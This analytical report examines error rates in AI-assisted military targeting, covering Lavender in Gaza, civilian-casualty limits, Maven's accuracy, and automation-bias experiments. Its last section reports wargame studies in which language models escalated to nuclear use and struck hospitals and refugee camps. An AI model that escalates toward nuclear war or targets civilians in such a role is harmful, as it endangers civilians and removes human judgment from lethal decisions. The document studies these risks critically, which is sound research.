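The figure does not show how Unit 8200 determined which identifications in its sample were correct. If its analysts checked Lavender's results against the same phone data that Lavender had used, they would have missed phones that had been passed to other people, and the real error rate would be higher. Sampling also adds some uncertainty, since Abraham reports that the unit checked several hundred targets. If it found 30 errors among 300, the true rate could plausibly be about 7% to 14%, or roughly 2,600 to 5,200 people on a list of 37,000.

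How much error commanders accept also depends on what counts as an error. In the passage that Longreads (2024) excerpts, Abraham's article puts "errors" in quotation marks and mentions people with only a loose connection to a militant group. An analyst could count identifying such a person as a correct result, even though that person might not be a lawful target.

Later steps could add more mistakes. A second program, "Where's Daddy?", reportedly alerted officers when a marked person came home. If Lavender's identifications and the tracking were each right 90% of the time, and their errors were independent, 81% of strikes would find the intended militant at home. The 90% for tracking is hypothetical, since nobody has published a figure.

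An average error rate of 10% means that the weakest accepted cases were less than 90% certain, unless every name was equally certain. By the decision rule, the army was then treating a wrongful killing as less than nine times as bad as a missed militant, and perhaps much less. One officer defended this by saying that a junior militant isn't worth much manpower, so "you're willing to take the margin of error". That explains why the army didn't want to spend time on checks, but it doesn't justify the strikes, because missing a less important target does less harm, so the army should have required more certainty before striking.

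### Limits on civilian deaths

The 10% doesn't include bystanders. Before a strike, staff estimate how many civilians it will kill, based on the weapon, the building and the number of people likely to be inside. Many armies set a cut-off above which a more senior person must approve the strike. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US strikes expected to kill 30 or more civilians reportedly needed the defense secretary's approval. A cut-off like this assigns responsibility for approving strikes, but commanders still have to weigh each strike below it.

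Two of Abraham's sources said that early in the Gaza war they were allowed to kill 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a low-ranking militant. For strikes on the most senior militant commanders, the limit was above 100. One officer recalled that the limit for junior militants varied and was once as low as five. The sources also said that estimates were imprecise because nobody knew exactly who was in a building.

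These limits on bystander deaths matter far more than the error rate. If an army carries out ten strikes on junior suspects, misidentifies one suspect, and kills 15 bystanders in each strike, 151 civilians die, including the misidentified man. Perfect identification would cancel one strike and save 16 people, while lowering the limit from 15 to five would save 100. The sources described maximums, so actual deaths per strike may have been much lower.

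By the extended rule, an army that strikes one junior militant expecting to kill 15 civilians, the most the limit allows, treats those deaths together as less serious than letting the militant go. An expert at the US State Department told the Guardian they had never heard of such a ratio being acceptable for low-level fighters.

Estimates of civilian harm also depend on identifying the target correctly. If a database lists a school as a barracks, an error similar to the one at Minab, staff may expect few civilians there, and the strike can fall within even a strict limit.

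### The Israeli military's reply

In *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (The Guardian, 2024), the Israeli military describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It denies using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It says that analysts must independently examine each target, that commanders assess proportionality for each strike, and that most munitions are precision-guided. A spokesman added that each target needs approval from an intelligence officer and a field commander (Schrader, 2024, *Israel defends using AI database Lavender of alleged Hamas targets*).

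The military later said, in a statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post, that its AI tools had "minimized collateral damage" and made the process more accurate. It gave no error rate, so outsiders can't test the claim. By contrast, Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four Israeli digital tools rely on faulty data and inexact approximations.

Some of the dispute may be about the difference between orders and practice. A directive can require an independent examination of every target while an officer under pressure spends 20 seconds on each one. But the two sides also contradict each other on whether Lavender predicts who is a militant. The army could settle much of this by releasing review times, rejection rates and the report on the 90% sample. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that nobody can fully verify the claims without access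 to such records, but that the evidence suggests speed mattered more than accuracy.

### The one-in-a-million standard for nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons designers have worked to far stricter written limits for decades. In 1968 Carl Walske, a senior Pentagon official for atomic energy, set the criteria for US warheads. In normal storage and handling, the probability of an accidental nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. In an accident such as a fire or plane crash, it must not exceed one in a million. If an explosion starts at a single point in the warhead's conventional explosive, the chance of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT must also be at most one in a million.

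Lavender's reported error rate is 100,000 times higher than the one-in-a-million limit for an accident with one nuclear warhead. The two numbers measure different things, since Lavender's errors are wrongly marked people and a nuclear explosion could kill many thousands. Still, the warhead limit shows that armed forces can set a numerical limit on error when they consider the harm bad enough.

A nuclear deterrent must always work when the president orders its use and never go off otherwise, which the political scientist Peter Feaver called the always/never dilemma. Making a single threshold for detonation stricter would reduce accidents but make an authorised launch more likely to fail, so engineers added independent conditions instead. A warhead may need both a distinctive electrical signal and the acceleration of a real missile flight, which a proper launch routinely provides but an accident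 is very unlikely to. Some of its essential parts are also built to fail in a fire before the safety devices do.

Targeting software could use the same approach by adding a check, based on a second source of evidence, that a real target would pass and a mistaken one usually wouldn't. This would be harder, because engineers know how a warhead's parts behave in a fire much better than anyone knows how a militant's phone records differ from a civilian's.

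Walske's criteria apply only to nuclear detonations that happen without a proper order. No comparable public limit exists for the probability that a president orders a nuclear strike because of a false warning, even though Brzezinski had counted seven false alarms by 1978.

### How accurate is Maven?

Published accuracy figures for Maven are few and old. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites a Defense One report that the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy a week into its first combat trials in late 2017. At the time, it was analysing drone video for special operations forces.

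A lower figure for Maven appeared in early 2024, when it correctly identified objects such as tanks about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps. The Kyiv Independent cited these results from Bloomberg in an article on Maven's mixed performance in Ukraine. The tests used different images, and probably harder ones, so the results don't show that Maven got worse after 2017.

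A commander can't work out from either figure how many of Maven's flags are wrong, because that also depends on the false-positive rate and the base rate in the area.

The comparison with soldiers is more useful, though it doesn't settle whether to use the software. If the soldiers and Maven made independent mistakes, both would be wrong in only 6.4% of cases (16% of 40%), and analysts could recheck the cases where they disagreed. That benefit disappears if people see Maven's answer first and tend to accept it. An army may also prefer a less accurate system because the system can search far more images than analysts can.

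By December 2026 the Pentagon had apparently published no comparable test of the current platform, which now includes newer image classifiers and language models. The platform may well be much better now. General Michael Kurilla, a former head of Central Command, said it could handle more than 1,000 targets every 24 hours, but the public has no figure for how often it errs.

### How tolerance drifts

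An army can become more tolerant of error without anyone deciding that it should, most easily through a quota. Suppose software ranks possible targets by probability, and the 1,500th on the list has a 90% chance of being a real target while the 5,000th has a 60% chance. A leader who asks for 5,000 strikes instead of 1,500 lowers the threshold for a strike from 90% to 60%. Under the decision rule, this means counting a wrongful strike as one and a half times as bad as a miss, down from nine times.

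Something like this reportedly happened in Gaza. Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that AI supplied targets at unprecedented speed and made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. A summary of his article by the Turkish state broadcaster TRT Haber, *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, recounts a cabinet meeting 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, said the army had hit 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000. Halevi replied that those were the approved targets. By day 35 the army had announced 15,000. TRT Haber is hostile to Israel and its account is third-hand, but it fits what an officer told Abraham, that superiors shouted, "Bring us more targets."

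A faster tempo has a similar effect when staff numbers stay the same, because hurried reviewers let more errors through under the same written standard. Commanders may also start to waive checks they had thought essential at a slower pace. The Decoder cites a Wall Street Journal report that US forces hit more than 3,000 targets in the first days of the Iran war, while the bodies meant to oversee lethal decisions were underfunded.

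A threat can be a better reason to lower the threshold for firing. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed a missile was about to hit them. Firing on weaker evidence is rational at such moments, because failing to stop a real missile could kill the crew. The danger is that the lower threshold remains after the threat has passed, or spreads to people who were never under threat, such as officers choosing which homes to bomb.

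The Air Force's rule on grounding aircraft requires a new signature when a new risk is discovered, but most targeting systems have no similar rule. As a modest substitute, The Cove's article suggests keeping a record after each AI-derived strike that lists the model, its confidence and how people verified the target. An auditor could use these records to see when the average confidence of approved strikes began to fall.

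The records would also have to show who was killed. According to TRT Haber's summary, the Israeli army recorded as a terrorist everyone killed after Lavender had marked them, and by August 2026 it had examined only about 150 cases from tens of thousands of strikes. If that is accurate, the army's data would show almost no misidentifications, whether the true rate was 1% or 30%.

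## How often do people catch a machine's mistakes?

In controlled experiments, people have resisted between about a third and more than nine-tenths of a machine's wrong advice. Much of the difference seems to come from what people could still see when the machine gave its answer and how busy they were.

### Right instruments, wrong instructions

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students that she and two colleagues published in 1999. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. The eight simulated flights included 100 events in total, such as a gauge entering its red zone, and the student had to press the right button for each. Half the students also had a computerised aid that announced events and told them what to do.

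The aid gave no announcement for six of the 100 events and a wrong instruction for another six. The experimenters had warned the students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and the map were always right.

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it didn't announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Psychologists call this an omission error, a failure to act because the machine raised no alarm. The students also made commission errors, following the aid's wrong instructions 65% of the time although an instrument on the same screen contradicted them. Only one student never followed a wrong instruction, and nearly a quarter followed all six. The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing on average that it was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%.

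Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the gap between the two groups as cause for "alarm bells" about cockpit design. But the students with the aid did better overall, with 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84 for those without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses than the other group on the 88 events that the aid handled properly, and about six fewer on the 12 that it didn't. If they had behaved the same way with an aid that failed on about 20 events, they would have had no advantage. This comparison treats all events as equally important. If following a wrong instruction meant bombing a bus, six extra errors could easily outweigh 11 extra correct responses.

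The engineer Mary Cummings applied this research to military decisions made under time pressure. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, she accepts that full automation is often best for rigid tasks in which the system rarely fails. She worries about decisions made in changing conditions, as most targeting decisions are. Designers who choose how much of these decisions to automate are making a social and ethical choice as well as a technical one.

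### Friendly or hostile aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

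People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. With other factors held constant, people who knew least about AI switched 20% of the time after AI advice. The rate peaked at 25% among those with some knowledge and fell to 16% among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand.

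Changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, though. In practice rounds with no time limit, the average participant identified 2.65 of five aircraft correctly, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by following advice of any quality. The curve therefore shows which people follow a machine's advice, but not whether they can catch its errors.

In a follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) came closer to measuring that. In May 2025 they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had been to university. This time they analysed only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could match the aircraft to a guide. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets switched to it in an estimated 8.3% of cases and the civilians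 in 18.2%.

Kahn and her co-authors tentatively suggest that military education and training in AI explain the difference between the cadets and the civilians. But the cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice compared with the civilians' 52%. The statistical model adjusts for this, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. In addition, the civilians took the test in 2022, when fewer people had used AI tools.

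The same paper reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of all trials, which would make too little trust far more common than too much. That figure is doubtful. The 516 cadet trials behind it are about as many as all the easy rounds with AI advice, so they probably include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was right and kept the answer after the AI agreed would then count as having rejected good advice.

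### Random advice about whom to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports much worse results from 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. After reminding participants that mistakes could kill children, the researchers showed them eight images for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol on each one marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall the symbol. A robot that had introduced itself as fallible agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

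When the robot disagreed with them, people reversed their judgment 58% of the time in the laboratory and 67% online. In those trials, their accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the laboratory and from 65% to 41% online, which is worse than chance. When the robot agreed with them, their confidence rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, even though its agreement carried no information.

The participants had some reason to follow the robot. Those online rated its ability at the task 3.8 out of 5 and their own 2.9. If you believe a machine is better than you and you can't look again, following it is sensible. Their belief was wrong, but the experiment gave them no feedback that might have corrected it. An analyst who sees a few seconds of footage, can't replay it, and never learns what the strike hit is in a similar position.

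| Experiment | Participants | Machine's failures | How often people went along |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, no announcement | Students | 6 of 100 events | 41% |
| Skitka, wrong instruction | Students | 6 of 100 events | 65% |
| Kahn and colleagues | Cadets | About half of the advice | 8% |
| Kahn and colleagues | Young civilians | About half of the advice | 18% |
| Holbrook and colleagues, laboratory | University sample | Random advice | 58% of disagreements |
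| Holbrook and colleagues, online | General public | Random advice | 67% of disagreements |

Holbrook's percentages include cases in which the robot was right, so they aren't strictly comparable with the others. The pattern still makes sense, because the cadets had just examined the aircraft and had a guide to compare it with. Skitka's students had reliable gauges but were busy with the joystick, and Holbrook's participants had only their memory to rely on.

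### Do professionals do better?

Professional pilots also miss a machine's mistakes. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of computerised airliners in simulated flights with automation failures. Imposing accountability on some of them made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not it had been imposed, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but this correlation may exist simply because careful people feel more accountable. When explaining their decisions afterwards, pilots were also likely to "remember" supporting cues that had never appeared. An inquiry should therefore be wary of a reviewer's sincere memory of having checked, as the case of the Vincennes crew had already shown.

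Radiologists are another useful comparison because they judge images for a living. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information did.

Officers in a command post have training, procedures and sometimes hours to spend on a target, which should help them catch more mistakes than the people in these experiments did. But they also face real danger, superiors who want results, and software that errs far less often than advice chosen at random, all of which could make them catch fewer. Of these experiments, Skitka's comes closest to a realistic error rate, and it produced some of the worst results. The cadets are the closest match to military staff, but they were about 22 years old, took a 12-minute survey for a tiny amount of course credit,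 and had never run a targeting cell.

None of these experiments tested whether officers or analysts catch errors in a language model's summary of intelligence, the kind of error behind the false report about the Chinese ship. A fluent paragraph may be harder to check than a friend-or-foe label, because it contains many claims and gives no obvious place to start. There is some evidence that people find such text convincing. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared advice from the language model GPT-4 with that of a *New York Times* ethics columnist. Readers found the two about equally useful, and 57% preferred the model's when they had to choose. These results don't show whether readers would notice if the model made something up.

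### People and AI against the better of the two

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), a fairly large effect. But it did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, and the loss was slightly larger for tasks that involved choosing between fixed options.

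The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one research team. In identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

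Soldiers recognised objects better than Maven in the early 2024 comparison, which is the favourable case for human checks. If a later version outperforms them, their corrections could lower its accuracy. The US Navy already applies this reasoning to catapult launches. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, notes that F/A-18 pilots must keep their hands off the stick during the launch because manual corrections make a crash more likely.

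A catapult launch is the same every time and the Navy can count the crashes, but targeting software may beat analysts on a set of test images and still do worse in an unfamiliar city. An accuracy score also counts a missed launcher and a bombed school as one error each.

### Why people miss errors

As software improves, its remaining errors become harder to catch, partly because a larger share of vetoes are mistaken. Suppose a person reviewing target recommendations stops 80% of the wrong ones and mistakenly vetoes 5% of the right ones. If the software is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, the reviewer stops 80 errors and vetoes 45 right recommendations, so most vetoes are justified. If engineers cut the errors to 10 in 1,000, the same reviewer stops eight errors and vetoes about 50 right recommendations. Six out of seven vetoes are now mistakes, and colleagues will notice. The reviewer learns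 to object less, which is reasonable most of the time but dangerous when the software fails. Consistent with this, Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied.

Time pressure gives people less chance to look for themselves. In the harder rounds of Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants changed their answers about three percentage points more often. They had less time in those rounds but also saw less of the aircraft, so the effect of time pressure alone isn't clear. In Gaza, one officer described 20-second reviews of Lavender's targets. Kahn and her co-authors, citing later reporting by *The Washington Post*, think the accounts of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong.

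The recommendation can also change which question a person tries to answer. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked with a robot or a human adviser for three months in a command simulation, then had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' lives in an imaginary war. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 30 of them changed their choice. After it recommended protecting civilians instead, 28 of those 30 changed again, although the facts were the same. The robot had about as much influence as the human.

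That exercise had no right answer, and no group chose again without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. But the result suggests that a reviewer who opens a target file headed "probable launcher" may go straight to choosing a weapon without asking whether the lorry is a launcher.

Sometimes, as with the stale database, the reviewer lacks the information needed to catch the error. If the software selects the image, crops it and writes the caption, even an attentive reviewer is mostly checking that the caption fits the crop. This isn't automation bias, so telling reviewers to be more sceptical won't fix it.

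In a 1992 paper recounted in The Conversation, Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn argued that people working with computers can come to feel less accountable for the consequences, and can even begin to attribute intentions to the computer. That would worsen the problem Sagan described, in which each checker relies on someone else to catch the error.

### What makes a review better?

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that teaching people about automation bias reduced commission errors, where they follow a wrong instruction, but not omission errors, where they miss a problem the machine didn't flag. This is plausible, because an instruction gives a trained person something to question, while nothing prompts them to look for an unflagged problem. In the same study, two-person crews did no better than individuals on either kind of error. The earlier calculation for two reviewers assumed that they work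 independently, but people sitting side by side at the same display apparently don't.

Asking people to judge before they see the advice is a popular remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which it reduced overreliance. Their own participants all judged first, yet most of the time they still changed their answers when the software disagreed. Judging first probably protects people only if they can still see the evidence when the advice arrives. Recording first judgments also shows how often the software's advice changes people's minds, and in which direction.

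Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither confidence scores nor explanations made a significant difference on average. People do respond to claims about how thoroughly a system has been tested. Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested and 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. The advice was equally unreliable in both cases, so the label did not improve accuracy. An honest label should help, but one that makes a system look better than it is would do harm, most of all to people who pay attention to test results.

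The strongest case is for giving reviewers separate information, based on the evidence from the radiologists and from the NORAD officers who could look at the sensors directly. In a targeting cell, a reviewer could work from fresh imagery and write down their own label before seeing the software's.

A force can test whether its human checks work by planting known errors among the real cases and counting how many the reviewers stop. Airport security does this by projecting images of fake weapons into baggage scans. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 67% and 89%. At a 1% error rate, waiting for 50 natural errors would take about 5,000 cases, and someone would have to establish the truth about each. Planting errors also makes them more common, which should keep reviewers looking. To test for omission errors, the force would have to plant real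 targets that the software leaves unflagged.

Someone could attack a target that was planted as a test and left in the system. NORAD's 1979 false alarm began when simulated missiles appeared on live screens. Test cases therefore need a block further down the chain that works even if everyone has forgotten about them.

Planted errors also test only for mistakes that somebody thought of. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) therefore want a second layer of oversight, in which people review results over days or weeks instead of one case at a time. An officer reviewing a single building is unlikely to notice that a database is out of date, but someone comparing a month of strikes with later imagery might see that the errors cluster among records nobody has updated since 2016.

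### Is a weak check better than none?

Even a reviewer who misses most of a machine's mistakes can be useful. If software recommends 1,000 strikes and 100 of them are wrong, a reviewer who catches only one in five of the wrong ones prevents 20 wrongful strikes.

Mistaken vetoes offset the benefit of stopping 20 wrongful strikes. If all errors matter equally, the reviewer does more harm than good after vetoing more than 20 of the 900 valid targets, or about 2%. But if a wrongful strike is nine times as bad as a missed target, stopping 20 of them makes up for 180 missed targets, or 20% of the valid ones. A reviewer can therefore make a targeting system less accurate but also less harmful. This is the main reason not to treat the results of Vaccaro and colleagues as a case for removing people from decisions to strike.

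The better objection is Sagan's, that safeguards can encourage commanders to push a system harder. If reviewers catch a share c of the errors, their benefit is gone once the number of errors reaching them has grown by a factor of 1/(1 − c), which is 1.25 for a reviewer who catches one in five. Suppose one recommendation in ten is wrong, and a commander feels safe enough with that reviewer to process 1,300 recommendations instead of 1,000. Then 104 errors get through, more than the 100 there would have been with nobody checking the original 1,000. The extra strikes would also hit more real targets, which this calculation leaves out. For a reviewer who catches four in five, the errors would have to grow fivefold to cancel the benefit.

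No experiment here measures how much extra risk people accept because someone else will sign off. The Pentagon's lighter safety requirements for software that only informs an operator are at least one written example of this tendency. Gaube and colleagues warn that an organisation creates an illusion of control when it makes people responsible for preventing harm but gives them no real means of doing so. A force could avoid much of the problem by holding the software to the standard it would need without a reviewer, and treating any errors the reviewer catches as extra protection.

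## What do language models do when they make the decisions in simulated crises?

Crisis simulations show what a language model chooses when nobody reviews its choice. Researchers describe a crisis, put the model in charge of a country or make it an adviser, and treat its answer as the decision. These simulations are probably as close as anyone can safely get to a command chain with no human check at the top.

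The simulations reveal three kinds of error, which news reports often merge. A model can escalate by raising the level of force or threat, give inconsistent answers to the same question, or break a rule, for instance by bombing a hospital. These errors can occur separately, since a model can consistently recommend the same reckless strike, and a war can start without anyone breaking a rule.

### How the simulations work

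*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) set the pattern for many later studies. Language models ran eight invented nations and could take actions such as negotiating trade, sending messages, and launching cyberattacks or nuclear strikes. A scoring system tracked how far each model escalated over time.

The output of a language model is partly random, so the same starting text can lead to peace in one run and a missile strike in the next. Researchers therefore run each game or question several times.

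Simulations differ in design, and the design affects the results. If the model chooses from a fixed list of actions, researchers can count its answers easily, but it can do only what is on the list. Free text removes that limit, but then somebody has to judge what each move achieves. Researchers can see how a crisis develops if the model plays a leader over many turns. They can't see this if the model only advises on a single decision, but they can put thousands of such questions to it.

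### Do the models escalate?

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) report that most of the models in Rivera's study escalated, suddenly and with no reliable pattern, and that in rare cases an arms race ended in nuclear use. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes what appears to be the same study and reports that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones.

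Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis that had no nuclear options. In later accounts of the study, Jensen and colleagues write that the models' responses "can be" more aggressive than the experts', while *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) calls the models significantly more aggressive. Both also say that changes to the scenario shifted the models' choices.

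Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had three newer models play rival nuclear powers in 21 games, lasting 329 turns in total. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Each model played a side 14 times, counting both sides of the game against itself, and the table shows the share of those times that it reached each of four levels of escalation.

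| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear level | Strategic nuclear threat | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only one of the three all-out wars was deliberate, and Gemini chose it. The other two came from a rule that simulates accidents by giving each nuclear-level action a 5 to 15% chance of turning into a more extreme one. In one game, GPT-5.2 ordered strikes "strictly limited to military targets", and the rule turned them into an attack on cities. Better judgment by the model wouldn't have prevented that error, because it happened after the decision.

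Sources disagree about what the 95% figure in the headlines counts. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies it to nuclear signalling, while Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time* applies it to nuclear use. Payne reports both, and both can be right, since each could mean 20 of the 21 games. But his count of tactical use includes every action above a certain level on the list, and two of those actions are only threats. He mentions three strategic threats made before either side had used a weapon. If nobody fired later in those games, the share with actual use would drop to 17 of 21, or 81%, which is still very high.

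GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on the setting. In games without a deadline, it reached the tactical nuclear level one time in six and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it reached that level all eight times and won six of the eight games. A buyer who tested it only in games without a deadline would have thought it cautious. The deadline may not explain the whole change, because the scenarios with deadlines also gave the models more alarming texts, including the line "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate".

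A bad forecast also led to a bad decision in one 12-turn game. On turn 11, Claude was far ahead and took an empty threat by GPT-5.2 as a sign of weakening resolve. It expected nothing worse than a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic strike and won. Across the games, opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, wargame researchers League and Dawson (2026) describe an informal set of games with a very different result. Models played two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute, with free-form moves and no assigned goals. They avoided war, and did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers then told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear. League and Dawson suspect that objectives cause escalation, but acknowledge that a few runs can't establish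 the cause. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie instead blame training texts full of deterrence theory and coercive strategy.

If their explanation is right, it offers little reassurance about command chains, because military orders normally contain an objective. If Panda and Reddie are right, models from different companies may share the same bias because they learn from similar texts. A second model used to check the first could then miss its errors, as a reviewer would if they relied on the same outdated database.

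The largest study so far gives much lower figures. Jensen and colleagues, from the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, asked eight models to advise a real country in 76 escalation scenarios. The models could choose no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of answers chose a nuclear option, and nearly all of those were threats. Every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it.

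These results conflict less than they seem to, because Payne's study counts games and the newer one counts single answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions by the two sides together. If each decision had an independent 1.9% chance of being a nuclear strike, the highest rate in the newer study, about 45% of such games would contain at least one. Small error rates add up over a crisis, as they do in a long command chain. The rest of the gap between the studies probably comes from the scenarios, the rules and the way each side reacts to the other.

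### Different answers to the same question

Shrivastava and colleagues found that rewording a crisis prompt or running the same prompt again changed the models' decisions. Touchent found that, in the same crisis, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

Jensen and colleagues measured consistency on a larger scale by giving every model each prompt five times. All five answers were the same on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24%, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On 11%, its answers included both a nuclear option and no escalation.

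Some of this variation comes from the test. The researchers shuffled the order of the options each time, though order had only a small effect, and they used a setting that allows a fair amount of randomness. An operator could reduce the randomness to make the model's answers more consistent, but the model might then repeat a bad answer.

If a command chain asks a model only once before acting, chance would decide which of these answers becomes the order. For the same reason, a single test run is weak evidence of how a model behaves. A simple safeguard is to ask several times and stop if the answers differ. This would have worked well for DeepSeek-V3.2, since 78% of its nuclear answers came from prompts that also produced non-nuclear answers. It would have helped less with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gave the most consistent answers and chose nuclear use most often.

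Some changes in the question should change the answer, and the country a model is advising may be one of them. The models chose a nuclear option 31% of the time on average when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. The difference could come from prejudice in the training data, or it could fairly reflect how those states behave. In a small sample the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers for China cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

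More urgent wording had less effect. The researchers added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The share of nuclear answers rose significantly for only three of the eight models, by at most 8.3 percentage points.

### Strikes on civilian targets

The law of war requires attackers to distinguish civilians from military targets. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapted Rivera's code to measure how often models break this rule. In each game, the same model ran all six invented nations in an air conflict lasting 14 turns. Each nation chose three actions per turn from a list of 30. Half of the actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Three models each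 played 30 games, set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

He also gave each dual-use or civilian strike an expected number of civilian casualties, averaged from three real attacks. The number was 5 for a bridge, 210 for a hospital and 221 for a residential area.

| Model | Games with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per game | Dual-use strikes per game | Expected casualties per dual-use or civilian strike, early to late turns |
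|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 | 25 to 37 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 | 13 to 22 |
| Gemini-2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 | 12 to 23 |

The strikes on civilian targets are the clear breaches, because attacks on dual-use targets can be lawful. Each model played 30 games, and only LLaMA and Gemini differed significantly from each other in the number of civilian strikes. That number did not vary significantly by region.

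The models weren't choosing at random. In each game, six nations chose three actions on each of 14 turns, for a total of 252 choices. Random picks from the list would have produced about 42 civilian strikes per game, but even LLaMA made fewer than four.

However, those strikes were clustered. Gemini's average of 0.90 amounts to 27 civilian strikes in 30 games, all in about five of the games. LLaMA's roughly 104 strikes occurred in about 20 games. For both models, a game with any civilian strikes had about five, so the averages understate how bad a single game can be. One possible reason for the clustering is that all six nations read the same summary of events, so one attack on a city led to another in retaliation.

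Drinkall's models chose targets that the list labelled as hospitals or refugee camps, whereas at Minab the records wrongly described a school as a military site. The models' error is easier to prevent, because a separate program can refuse any target with a civilian label, though this wouldn't have protected the mislabelled school. A limit on expected deaths would also have ruled out the models' choices, since all five civilian options exceeded the cut-off of 30 that US forces reportedly used in Iraq in 2003.

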